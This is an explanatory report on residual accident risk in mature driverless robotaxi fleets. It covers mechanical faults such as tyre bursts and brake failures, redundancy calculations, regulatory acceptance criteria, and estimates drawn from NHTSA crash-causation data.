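# Accident risk in a mature self-driving fleet: mechanical faults, the response of nearby vehicles, and the validation needed

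## What remains when the driving software is good

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive a car without a human driver. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) observe the road. Computers identify the objects around the car, predict how they will move and choose a path, and motors and valves then steer and brake. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) combines the slightly different definitions in European, German and Swiss rules into one. Under this definition, the system must also recognise its own technical malfunctions and the limits of its operating domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and times for which engineers designed it. For example, BMW's first "eyes-off" system, described in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), works only in motorway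 traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, and with a person still in the driving seat.

A driverless fleet is a group of cars that run under one such system with nobody at the wheel, mostly as robotaxis. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has the largest in the United States, with 4,488 vehicles in November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide had 2,768 and more than 1,800 robotaxis at their latest counts (Huxiu, 2026, *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？*). Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

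Most research on the safety of self-driving cars concerns how well they perceive their surroundings and make decisions. However good the driving software is, a robotaxi's brakes, tyres, steering and power supply can still fail, and people in other cars will still make mistakes around it.

### Four groups of causes

It helps to sort accidents by where the trouble started.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
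| Software errors | The system misses a pedestrian, misjudges a gap, or enters a closed lane |
| Hardware and mechanical faults | A brake line leaks, a steering motor seizes, the computers lose power |
| Other road users | A driver runs a red light, or looks at a phone and hits the car from behind |
| Environment | Flash ice, a bank of fog, a ladder lying in the lane |

Kröger and Brettin list nearly thirty reasons why an automated car might have to break off a trip, including reasons from all four groups. They sort them into causes inside the operating domain, causes at its edge, and causes the designers never considered, because they are interested in what should happen to the stranded car afterwards. For accident risk, sorting by origin is more useful because it points to the remedy. For example, a workshop can repair a leaking brake line but can't prevent another driver from running a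 red light.

The boundaries between these groups are not always clear. A lost radio link belongs with hardware if the aerial has broken and with the environment if the car is in a dead spot. A bald tyre on an icy bend belongs in both the hardware and environment groups. A flood is an environmental hazard, but if the car detects the water and drives on, the case belongs in the first group because continuing was the software's decision. The environment group keeps only hazards that no reasonable system could have detected or avoided in time.

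### What it means to assume the first group away

Driving software is mature, as the term is used here, when its errors of perception and decision no longer cause most of the fleet's accidents. It can still make some errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet has 100 crashes a year: 60 from software, 5 from hardware, 30 from other road users and 5 from the environment. If better software cuts the 60 to 6, the fleet has 46 crashes. Hardware is no less reliable and still causes five of them, but its share has risen from 5% to 11%. Other road users now account for nearly two thirds.

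Real crashes would be harder to separate by cause, since many have more than one. Better software would also prevent some crashes that other people start, for example by braking earlier when another driver runs a red light.

Two international standards help show what the assumption covers. As Werling and colleagues explain, ISO 26262 covers faults, meaning broken hardware and software that departs from its specification. ISO 21448 covers systems that have no such fault but still perform too poorly, such as a perception system that occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian. Mature software resolves most of the problems covered by ISO 21448 and the software faults covered by ISO 26262, but hardware can still break.

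Parts can still break when the driving software is good, and the software then has to detect the fault and respond to it. In a car with driver assistance, engineers can rely on the driver. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system whose steering force is capped so that the driver can probably correct any error below the cap. A driverless car has nobody to make that correction. Software with an excellent record in ordinary traffic may also have handled very few mechanical failures, such as burst tyres, so that record is weak evidence of how well it would respond to one.

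The assumption that the driving software is good does not yet hold. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo issued two recalls in November 2026, one because its cars could enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving in them, and the other over their response to police who direct traffic by hand. It also reports that California had already barred the cars from its freeways. Recalls don't show what share of accidents software causes, and Waymo reported no collisions in the closed lanes, but software is not mature if its driving decisions lead a regulator to take the fleet off the freeway. A fleet whose software is far from mature can still compare well with human drivers. Waymo puts its rate of serious-injury crashes 95% below a human benchmark for surface streets.

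### Faults, failures and second ways of doing things

Engineers distinguish a fault, which is a defect in a part, from a failure, which is the loss of the part's function. A small crack in a brake hose is a fault, and the car may drive for months with it. If the hose then splits under hard braking and the pressure drops, the brake on that wheel has failed. An inspection before the hose splits can find the crack.

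Redundancy is a second way of performing a function when the first one fails. Cars have long had two separate hydraulic brake circuits, so that a leak in one leaves the other working. Werling and colleagues work through a more elaborate case, a teaching example with three sensors of different kinds: a camera, a lidar and a radar. The car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of the three detect one. In 1,000 trial encounters the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. The estimated probabilities of a miss are then 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, a standard adjustment that keeps a sensor with a clean record from counting as perfect. The car fails to brake if two or more sensors miss at once, which has the probability

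p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

The first three terms are the chances that each pair of sensors misses. Each of these terms includes the case in which all three sensors miss, so the last term subtracts the two extra counts. The result is about 1.1 misses in 100,000, though no single sensor has a miss rate below about 1 in 1,000. To reach the same estimate by testing only the braking function as a whole, engineers would need about 100,000 stops without a miss, a hundred times as many encounters.

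The formula assumes that the sensors fail independently. Suppose that spray from a lorry blinds the camera and the lidar together in one encounter out of 10,000. The probability of that event alone would be nine times the total that the formula gives. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several parts that were supposed to back each other up.

When a car cannot safely continue, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. If one of its two power supplies fails on a motorway, for example, it might slow down, signal and pull on to the hard shoulder. The stopped state at the end is called the minimal risk condition. Kröger and Brettin stress that this state has the least risk in the circumstances but is not necessarily safe. A car on a hard shoulder with lorries passing a metre away is still in some danger.

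Lorries behind a failing car might get a warning through V2X ("vehicle to everything"), which is radio messaging between vehicles, or between vehicles and roadside equipment. A car that is losing speed with a failed motor could alert a driver 200 metres back who cannot see it past a van. The message helps only if the other vehicle has a receiver, so its benefit depends largely on the equipped share, the fraction of vehicles on the road that can send and receive such messages.

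Residual risk is the harm that still gets past all these measures. Werling and colleagues note that safety analysts often define risk as expected harm, which weights the likelihood of each bad outcome by its severity. Even if a fleet operator monitors tyre pressures and replaces tyres early, scrap metal will still occasionally cut a tyre open, and the injuries expected from such cases are part of the fleet's residual risk.

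### Random and systematic failures

Some failures affect one car at a time, such as a worn bearing, a cracked solder joint or a hose pierced by a stone. Engineers call these random failures. They can predict roughly how many a large fleet will have, but not which car will have the next one. Werling and colleagues give the example of a braking system failure, which collecting more data will not make less likely. More data does improve the estimate of how often it happens.

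A systematic failure comes from a design error, which is present in every copy of the design. Waymo's recall over flooded roads is an example. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the filing with the US road-safety regulator, covers 3,791 driving systems and gives the estimated share with the defect as 100%, which includes the systems in cars that had not met that stretch of water.

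Random and systematic failures need different evidence. Engineers can measure the rate of random failures by running many parts for many hours and dividing the number of breakages by the total hours, because each part is a more or less separate trial. Ten thousand cars with the same design error are closer to one trial, because each will do much the same thing in the same circumstances, and cars that never meet those circumstances add no information about the error. Engineers therefore have to look for the circumstances themselves, by reviewing the design and building tests around the conditions that might expose the error. A single event can be enough to show that the design is at fault, as it was with the flood. Fitting a new pump of the same type repairs a random failure, but a systematic one will come back until somebody changes the design.

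Hardware can fail systematically as well as randomly. A tyre whose construction makes its tread peel off in hot weather fails systematically, and so does every wheel that mechanics tighten to a wrong figure in the workshop manual. Mature driving software does not remove such errors.

### A front tyre bursts at 100 km/h

In a hypothetical example, a driverless car is travelling at 100 km/h (28 metres per second) in the middle lane of a motorway when its left front tyre bursts. The car has no backup for that tyre, since it has only one at each corner.

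How often a tyre fails at this speed depends on its age and pressure, the debris on the road and the operating domain. A fleet that stays off motorways will seldom have such a failure. Records from privately owned cars may overstate or understate the rate for robotaxis, because an operator can inspect its tyres every night but a robotaxi covers far more kilometres in a year than a family car.

The damaged corner drags and loses grip, which pulls the car to the left. If the car's heading swings by two degrees, it drifts sideways at about one metre per second. A car of ordinary width has about 80 centimetres to spare on each side of a motorway lane, so it crosses the line in less than a second unless the system steers against the pull. The system then has to slow the car. Gentle braking, at 3 m/s², stops it in about nine seconds and 130 metres.

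How hard the drivers behind must brake depends on how hard the damaged car brakes. Suppose the next car follows one second behind, a gap of 28 metres, and its driver needs a second and a half to react. If the damaged car brakes gently, the follower can avoid it by braking only slightly harder, at about 3.4 m/s². If the damaged car brakes at 7 m/s², the follower needs more than 9 m/s², which is at or near the limit for an ordinary car on a dry road. An early V2X warning would let the follower start braking sooner. Stopping as fast as possible may therefore be worse for everybody else than braking gently, even though it looks cautious from inside the damaged car.

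How would anyone know the answers? The residual risk from burst tyres, per kilometre, is

R = f × p × h

where f is the number of bursts per kilometre, p is the probability that a burst ends in a crash, given how the car and the traffic around it respond, and h is the average harm in such a crash. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a tyre bursts once in 10 million kilometres and that one burst in fifty ends in a crash with injuries. The fleet then has one such crash in every 500 million kilometres. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, or about 437 million kilometres. Even if they had covered all of that distance at motorway speed, the expected number of these crashes would be less than one. If p were twice as high, the expected number would still be less than two, so the crash record could hardly tell the two cases apart.

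The separate factors are easier to estimate. Workshop and roadside records can supply f, because they include the forty-nine bursts out of fifty that hurt nobody. To estimate p, engineers can deliberately burst a tyre at 100 km/h, on a test track or in simulation, and measure how far the car strays from its lane. This method, called fault injection, works well for studying the car's response but less well for studying the response of nearby traffic, because it would be unethical to put an unsuspecting driver one second behind the test car.

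## Deciding what level of risk counts as small

Even with a perfect estimate of the risk from burst tyres, judging whether that risk is acceptable requires an acceptance criterion, the level of risk below which the fleet counts as safe enough. Somebody has to choose this criterion before the results come in, because an operator that chooses afterwards can pick whichever measure makes its fleet look best.

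### Which harm, per what, and for whom

Road deaths are the most reliable harm to count because few go unrecorded, but they are rare. Minor injuries are common enough for an operator to learn something from them within months, but many go unreported. In BMW's framework, Werling and colleagues set separate limits for all injuries, for severe or fatal injuries, and for deaths, and the system has to meet every one. A car that caused fewer deaths than human drivers do, but more minor injuries because it braked abruptly, would fail.

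People can also get hurt without a collision. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) lists hard braking, moving doors, electric shocks and fire among the hazards. These matter for a fleet with failing parts, since a car that stops hard because of a false alarm from a brake sensor may injure a passenger.

The next choice is whether to measure risk per mile, per hour or per year. Miles are best for comparing two ways of making the same trip. Hours are convenient for engineers, who often express part failure rates per hour. The public mostly notices deaths per year, but that number rises as a fleet grows, even if each car is as safe as before.

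To see how much the denominator matters, take a fleet of 4,000 cars, slightly smaller than Waymo's. It drives 200 million miles a year at an average of 30 mph, which is about 6.7 million hours of driving. One possible limit is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, or one death in 10 million hours. It comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's rules for approving driverless vehicles. Under that limit the fleet may have 0.67 deaths a year, or one per 300 million miles. At other average speeds the same hourly limit gives different results:

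| Average speed | Hours to drive 200 million miles | Deaths allowed per year | Miles per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 13.3 million | 1.33 | 150 million |
| 30 mph | 6.7 million | 0.67 | 300 million |
| 60 mph | 3.3 million | 0.33 | 600 million |

So an hourly limit allows a fleet in slow city traffic four times as many deaths per mile as a fleet on fast roads. An operator could also lower its hourly death rate by counting the time its cars spend waiting at the kerb, so the limit should count only hours spent driving.

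NHTSA estimated that 1.20 people died on US roads in 2024 for every 100 million vehicle miles. At that rate, 200 million miles would bring 2.4 deaths, about 3.6 times as many as the EU figure allows at 30 mph. The comparison is rough because the national rate includes rural highways, motorcycles and drunk drivers, while a robotaxi fleet may work mostly on city streets. Differences in counting can also skew it. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate includes that one death and the miles of both cars. If an operator counts every death in any crash involving its cars, its rate includes the whole death but only its own miles, so its fleet looks worse than the national figure even if it is equally safe.

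An average also doesn't show how the deaths are spread over time. An average of 0.67 deaths a year could mean two crashes every three years that each kill one person, or a single event that kills 67 people once a century. The expected harm is the same, but many people would find the second much harder to accept. For a fleet in which one fault can affect many cars on the same day, a limit on the average may need a second limit on how often a single cause kills many people.

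Whether a risk counts as small also depends on whose harm is included. Passengers choose to ride and get something in return, whereas a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi may never have used one. If an operator counted only harm to its passengers, it could improve its record by using heavier cars that protect the people inside and do more harm to everyone else.

An operator also has to decide whether to count crashes that other people cause. Werling and colleagues exclude collisions that result from another road user's misconduct and that the system could not have prevented. That is reasonable for judging BMW's engineering, but in a fleet with mature software, such collisions may make up most of the remaining crashes. An operator that excludes them from its own figures must also exclude them from the figures for human drivers, or the fleet will look safer by comparison than it is.

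### Compared with what

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists four of the justifications that the performance standard ISO 21448 offers for accepting a risk. The risk can be lower than with human drivers, which is called a positive risk balance, or as low as reasonably practicable. A new system can also be at least as good as the comparable one it replaces, or add little to the lowest natural death rate of any age group. Lawmakers often compare the system with a careful and competent driver instead.

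The case for a positive risk balance is that a fleet safer than the average driver lowers the expected harm with each mile it takes over from human drivers, so keeping it off the road until it is even safer means more deaths in the meantime. The usual objection is that the average is a low standard, because it includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. Someone who would otherwise ride with a sober, experienced taxi driver could be worse off in a robotaxi that is only slightly safer than average.

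Werling and colleagues deal with part of this objection by requiring the system's injury rate to stay below the human rate even after it is multiplied by a safety factor greater than one. In their example, which uses illustrative numbers, human drivers in motorway traffic jams cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries per hour. With a safety factor of two, the system would have to stay below 0.75 × 10⁻⁷. The example shows why the human figures must come from the same operating domain. Ten deaths in a billion hours is only a tenth of the EU's 10⁻⁷, so a traffic-jam system could meet the EU figure and still be far more dangerous than the drivers it replaces.

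A positive risk balance also doesn't rule out deaths from neglected maintenance. Suppose human drivers would cause 2.4 deaths over the fleet's 200 million miles, and good software has cut deaths from driving errors and other road users to 0.3. The operator could then neglect the fleet's brakes and tyres until they caused another death every year, and the total would still be 1.3 deaths, compared with 2.4 for human drivers.

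Comparing the system with a careful and competent driver excludes drunk and distracted drivers from the benchmark. This standard is also close to what passengers expect and what courts demand of a human driver. Nobody publishes crash statistics for such drivers, however, so a manufacturer has to construct the benchmark itself. It can select crash data from suitable drivers, or it can model how a good driver would behave in a given situation and require the system to do at least as well. A proposed amendment to UN guidance, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would allow either approach or a mixture, without presuming that any of these is better, and would have manufacturers explain their choice. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same criterion with quite different cars.

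This criterion is also more useful for judging the response to a fault than for limiting how often faults occur. It is fairly clear how a competent driver responds to a burst tyre, but less clear how often such a driver's tyres burst. A careful owner checks the tyre pressures, but driving skill does not prevent a solder joint from cracking.

Under a duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, the operator should take any further cheap measure that would prevent deaths, even after the fleet reaches a target. Suppose a better tyre sensor costs $50 per car per year, or $200,000 for the 4,000 cars, and would prevent one death in a hundred years. Each prevented death then costs $20 million. An operator that values preventing a death at $10 million might refuse, but under British safety law a company may refuse only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and a factor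 of two might not be enough. The decision then depends on what "grossly" means and on the operator's own cost estimates. This approach would catch the neglected brakes and tyres, but it sets no maximum level of risk, so a dangerous fleet could pass if every improvement were expensive enough.

A fixed numerical rate sets a maximum that everyone can see, that is the same for every company, and that engineers can divide among hazards. But the rate usually comes from human crash statistics, and it goes out of date as ordinary cars get safer. A single rate also cannot suit both a shuttle at 15 mph and a car on a motorway. Demonstrating a rate as low as 10⁻⁷ per hour by driving alone takes an enormous distance, so the precision of the target can suggest more certainty than the evidence supports.

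It would be sensible to combine these criteria for a mature fleet. A fixed rate, set well below the rate for human drivers on the same roads, would be the ceiling. Even below it, the operator would still have to make every reasonably practicable improvement.

### Risk to particular groups

A fleet can meet a risk limit on average and still make the roads more dangerous for some people. Suppose human drivers would kill 1.6 people in cars and 0.8 on foot over 200 million miles, while the fleet would kill 0.2 in cars and 1.0 on foot over the same distance. Total deaths fall by half, from 2.4 to 1.2, but pedestrian deaths rise by a quarter. The pedestrians did not agree to this added risk, and most of the benefit goes to people in cars.

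The fleet still saves more than one life a year, and banning it would sacrifice those lives to prevent 0.2 pedestrian deaths. That would be a strong argument for allowing the fleet if the only alternative were a ban, but there are usually other options. The operator could have its cars drive more slowly near crossings, and a regulator could apply the criterion to pedestrians and passengers separately, so that gains for one group could not offset losses for the other.

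Separate criteria need more evidence, however. With about one pedestrian death a year, it would take many decades to tell a rate of 1.0 from a rate of 0.8, and even longer for smaller groups such as wheelchair users. Betschinske and colleagues distinguish the risk in a single scenario from the average risk to society, and argue that safety validation must consider both. Scenario tests can partly make up for the scarce data. If the cars respond badly to people who step out from behind parked vans, tests of that scenario can reveal the weakness long before the death statistics do.

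### What the law requires

The 10⁻⁷ in the EU rules is an indicative figure, not a legal limit. It appears in a footnote as a value that "could be considered" when driverless vehicles enter the market, and it is based on crash data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria and may use other measures and methods if they can show that these leave no unreasonable risk. The European Commission defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall level of risk, for occupants and other road users, than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operating domain. The requirement is therefore close to a positive risk balance. Because the definition refers to overall risk, it also seems to allow lower risk for passengers to offset higher risk for pedestrians. Another clause forbids the system to put protecting occupants ahead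 of protecting people outside the car, but it concerns how the car behaves in an emergency and doesn't limit pedestrians' average risk.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026, mainly for automated valet parking, and left the footnote unchanged. According to the regulation, the scheme for driverless vehicles limits each manufacturer to registering 1,500 vehicles of one type per year in the EU. The amendment prepares for lifting the limit for valet parking, but the limit still applies to robotaxis, so an operator would need three calendar years to register 4,000 cars of a single type.

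A UN forum of governments adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The rules consist of two parallel texts, a UN Regulation under a 1958 treaty and a global technical regulation under a 1998 treaty. *UN automated driving regulation*, a summary by the law firm Shoosmiths, says the UN Regulation requires these systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and to pose no unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users.

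The UN Regulation is not yet in force. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect when that period ends in late January 2027.

The draft global technical regulation also has no quantitative performance requirement, according to another law firm's analysis, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Instead, the manufacturer has to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. The draft also includes a general rule that the system's driving behaviour must not cause a collision. Read strictly, that rule covers a collision caused by a car swerving after a sensor fault, but probably not one caused by a wheel falling off.

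Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if it can travel autonomously "safely and legally", where "safely" means to an acceptably safe standard. The Act requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles for applying this test, and to frame them so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and road safety in Great Britain improves as a result of their use. A fleet that drives as well as a careful person but draws most of its passengers from buses, which are safer than cars, might meet the first aim but work against the second.

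The United States had no federal regulation specifically for automated driving systems in March 2026, according to Sidley. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which cover parts such as brakes and tyres. NHTSA can order a recall if a defect poses an unreasonable risk, but no federal rule defines unreasonable risk as a rate for a whole fleet. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles. The US is a party to the 1998 treaty, but a global technical regulation made under it does not automatically change US law. NHTSA explained, when it asked for comments on the draft, that each country begins its own process to adopt all or part of the text, and that a country that finds it cannot do so tells the UN why.

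### Dividing the total among hazards

A limit for the whole fleet is of little help to the engineer who designs its brakes. She needs to know how much of the total her part may use up. Werling and colleagues therefore give each hazard a share, which they call a budget. For hazards that arise as short events, they estimate the injury rate as

injury rate = λ × p_b × p_c × p_i

where λ is how often the situation occurs per hour, p_b is the probability that the system responds wrongly, p_c is the probability that a collision follows, and p_i is the probability that the collision causes an injury of the given severity.

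One of their examples is a tree that falls on to a motorway during a traffic jam. They suppose one report of such a fall on German motorways in ten years and cautiously double the rate to one in five years. The tree endangers the automated car only if it lands in the gap between that car and the one in front, which they estimate happens 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour of driving. They then assume the worst case, in which the car does not react at all (p_b = 1) and always hits the tree (p_c = 1). One collision in ten causes a severe or fatal injury, so the rate of such injuries is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. This is 0.4% of the human rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour in their traffic-jam example. They accept the risk and require no special measure against falling trees.

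A partly blocked lane is far more common. The car in front steers round a vehicle that has stopped between two lanes, and the automated car behind suddenly has an obstacle ahead. In the example this happens once in 50 hours. If the automated car never reacted, it would always crash, and one crash in ten would be fatal. The result would be two deaths per thousand hours, which nobody could accept. Werling and colleagues set the budget for this hazard at 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour and solve the equation for the probability of a wrong response:

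p_b = 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

The system must therefore fail in no more than one of every two million such encounters. If the 4,000-car fleet met blocked lanes as often, it would have about 133,000 encounters a year, and the limit would allow one failure about every 15 years. No single sensor is likely to be that reliable, which is why BMW's design uses several.

Sometimes no realistic design can meet the budget. In another example, Werling and colleagues advise leaving out automatic lane changes because the planned sensors are not good enough. Similarly, a robotaxi operator that cannot make tyre failures at 70 mph safe enough can keep its cars on slower roads.

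Small risks in a budget can also add up unnoticed. The fallen tree looks negligible by itself, but 250 hazards of the same size would add up to the entire human rate in the traffic-jam example. An analyst who divides one large hazard into many small ones could accept each of them and miss the total. Somebody has to sum the accepted risks, and part of the budget should stay in reserve for hazards that nobody has thought of. Werling and colleagues also expect the shares to change during development, when one part turns out better than planned and another worse.

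Another method is to set a separate benchmark for a hazard, based on human driving. Betschinske and colleagues describe an example from ISO 21448 for emergency braking systems, which sometimes brake for no reason and may cause the car behind to run into them. The system must not brake falsely more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. Engineers calculate the average distance per collision for human drivers by dividing the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. This benchmark is strict because most false braking does not cause a crash, but it is also lenient because it includes rear-end collisions that the braking system could not have prevented.

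To cover one mechanical fault, burst tyres, the operator of the 4,000-car fleet could reserve 3% of its budget of 0.67 deaths a year (the share is again invented). That allows 0.02 deaths a year, or one in fifty years. At the rate assumed earlier, one burst in 10 million kilometres, the fleet would have about 32 bursts a year, so no more than one burst in 1,600 could end in a death. If workshop records then showed twice as many bursts as expected, the operator would have to replace tyres sooner, make each burst half as likely to kill, or take the difference from another hazard's share.

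## Estimating how often mechanical faults cause crashes

The budget for burst tyres used an invented failure rate. Most real data on mechanical faults come from cars with human drivers, which have covered far more miles than robotaxis. To apply these data to a driverless fleet, an analyst has to allow for differences in mileage, age, maintenance and equipment.

### The US crash causation survey

Between 2005 and 2007, NHTSA sent researchers to crash scenes around the United States to find out what had happened just before impact. According to NHTSA's *The National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), the agency selected areas of the country, then six-hour periods between 6 a.m. and midnight, then days of the week, and finally individual crashes. A crash qualified only if it had caused injury or damage, an emergency medical crew had set out for it, and the police and at least one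 of the first three vehicles involved were still there when the researcher arrived. One of those three also had to be a car or other light passenger vehicle that needed towing. The survey therefore leaves out minor collisions and all crashes between midnight and 6 a.m.

The researchers tried to reach each crash before tow trucks removed the vehicles and before drivers' memories faded. They investigated 6,949 crashes, 5,470 of which form a national sample. Statisticians weighted each crash in the sample according to its chance of selection, so a crash with a 1-in-400 chance counts as about 400 crashes. The whole sample represents about 2,189,000 crashes.

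For each crash, the researchers normally recorded one "critical reason". According to NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), this was the driver in 94% of crashes, the environment in about 2% and the vehicle in about 2%, and the rest were unknown. The figure for vehicles has a 95% margin of ±0.7 percentage points. It corresponds to about 44,000 crashes, which divide as follows:

| Part with the fault | Estimated crashes | Share of vehicle-related crashes |
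|---|---|---|
| Tyres and wheels | 15,000 | 35% (±11.4) |
| Brakes | 10,000 | 22% (±15.4) |
| Steering, suspension, transmission or engine | 2,000 | 3% (±3.3) |
| Other or unknown | 17,000 | 40% (±24.0) |

The margins are wide because 2% of 5,470 is only about 110 crashes. Brakes could account for 7% to 37% of the vehicle-related crashes. The data also include no separate figure for steering faults, which matter a great deal in a self-driving car.

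### Why a critical reason is not a cause

A critical reason is the immediate reason for the event that made the crash imminent, and it is often the last failure in a chain. NHTSA warns against treating it as the cause. Suppose a driver with badly worn brakes glances at a phone, brakes late and barely hits the car in front. A researcher would probably record inattention as the critical reason, even though good brakes would have stopped the car in time. A robotaxi with the same worn brakes might also have stopped in time, because it would have started braking sooner. Good driving software can therefore prevent some crashes that a mechanical fault would otherwise help cause.

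The researchers also examined the vehicles only from the outside, so they could see a shredded tyre but would probably have missed a leak inside a brake cylinder or a failed electronic part. NHTSA says its figures may not represent the role of such internal faults.

Choi (2012), in *Tire-Related Factors in the Pre-Crash Phase*, used the same survey but counted every crash in which a vehicle had a tyre problem beforehand, whether or not the tyre was the critical reason. There were about 190,000 such crashes (9% of all crashes), nearly thirteen times the 15,000 in which a tyre or wheel was the critical reason.

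Choi's count includes bald and underinflated tyres as well as blowouts, and Choi doesn't claim that they caused the crashes. A bald tyre may be the main reason a car leaves the road on a wet bend, but it may make no difference when another driver runs a red light on a dry day. The share of crashes that tyres helped to cause is therefore probably between 0.7%, the share in which a tyre or wheel was the critical reason, and Choi's 9%.

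Choi quotes an older NHTSA estimate that flat tyres and blowouts led to 78,392 crashes and 414 deaths a year before cars had tyre-pressure monitors. The survey's 15,000 crashes over two and a half years come to only 6,000 a year. But the survey covers a narrower set of crashes, and NHTSA advises against comparing the survey's estimates with those from other databases.

The survey is also nearly twenty years old. Only 2% of the vehicles in it had tyre-pressure monitors, which became compulsory on new light vehicles in the US in September 2007 and have probably made some tyre failures rarer since. Driver-assistance systems have also made some driving errors less dangerous, so it is hard to tell whether the share of crashes caused by mechanical faults has gone up or down.

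### How the mechanical share grows

Suppose that good driving software removed 95% of all other crashes while mechanical ones continued as before. Out of every 100 crashes, 2 mechanical ones would remain, along with 98 × 0.05 = 4.9 others. Mechanical faults would then cause 2 of the remaining 6.9 crashes, or 29%. In general, the new mechanical share is

s = m / (m + (1 − m)(1 − r))

where m is the mechanical share at the start and r is the fraction of other crashes that the software removes. The last column of this table applies the survey's margin, so m runs from 1.3% to 2.7%.

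| Other crashes removed | Crashes left out of 100 | Mechanical share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 2% | 1–3% |
| 80% | 21.6 | 9% | 6–12% |
| 90% | 11.8 | 17% | 12–22% |
| 95% | 6.9 | 29% | 21–36% |
| 99% | 3.0 | 67% | 57–74% |

Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, which would put it close to the 80% row if its cars had mechanical crashes as often as ordinary cars do. Mechanical faults would cause most crashes once the software had prevented about 98% of the other crashes. The software may be unable to prevent so large a share, because many non-mechanical crashes start with another driver's mistake.

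The mechanical share rises here only because other crashes become rarer. The same caution applies to any study of crash shares. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in automated and human-driven cars. This method needs no mileage data and can include every company that files crash reports with NHTSA, but it cannot show how often any type of crash happens.

The table also shows the limit on how much software improvements alone can reduce crashes. If mechanical faults cause two in 100 crashes and are left unaddressed, even perfect software can cut the total by at most 98%.

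### From a share to a rate

To estimate how many crashes mechanical faults will cause in a fleet, we need to convert their share of crashes into a rate per mile. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers on the streets where its cars drive is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. If 2% of these began with a mechanical fault, the rate would be about 0.075 per million miles. At that rate, the 4,000-car fleet would be in about 15 such crashes a year over its 200 million miles.

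Some of the faults would be in vehicles outside the fleet. Waymo's benchmark counts each vehicle in a crash separately, and US crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average. So roughly 8 of the 15 crashes would start with a fault in a fleet car and 7 with a fault in another vehicle, and the operator's maintenance could help prevent only the first 8.

This is a crude starting point. The survey covered crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, on all kinds of US roads, while Waymo's benchmark covers injury crashes on surface streets in a few cities. A robotaxi also differs from a private car in ways that could raise or lower the rate.

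### Mileage and wear

A robotaxi covers much more ground than a private car. NHTSA (2026) put the number of Waymo vehicles at 3,067 in January 2026, when it opened an investigation into a car that had struck a child near a school. Waymo has said that it drives over 4 million miles a week. Together these figures give

4 million × 52 / 3,067 ≈ 68,000 miles per car per year.

Later figures give a lower result, about 50,000 miles per car per year. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts Waymo's driving at 50 million miles a quarter, and DiMauro put the fleet at 4,000 cars in the same month, October 2026. Some of the difference may come from new cars that had not yet started carrying passengers.

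A private car that is driven 12,000 miles a year and inspected annually goes 12,000 miles between inspections. On the same schedule, a robotaxi that covers 50,000 miles a year would go far enough between inspections to wear out a set of tyres. Its operator therefore has to schedule maintenance by distance as well as by date.

High mileage doesn't necessarily mean more faults per mile, however. Rubber perishes and metal corrodes with time, so a car that covers 50,000 miles in one year has had less time to deteriorate in these ways than one that takes four years. Tread wears down with distance, and each pothole adds wear to the suspension. City driving also involves more stops, turns and kerbs per mile than motorway driving. An analyst would need a separate rate for each kind of wear, because a single figure per mile or per year would be wrong for some parts.

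Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Empty trips wear out the car as much as trips with a passenger, but a fault during one can hurt only people outside the car.

### Newer cars and professional maintenance

Good maintenance could prevent many tyre problems. Choi found that 26% of the tyres in the crash survey with no more than 2/32 of an inch (1.6 mm) of tread were on cars that had a tyre problem before the crash, compared with 2.4% of tyres with at least 7/32 of an inch. About 10% of tyres that were more than 25% underinflated were on cars with a tyre problem, compared with 3.4% of correctly inflated tyres.

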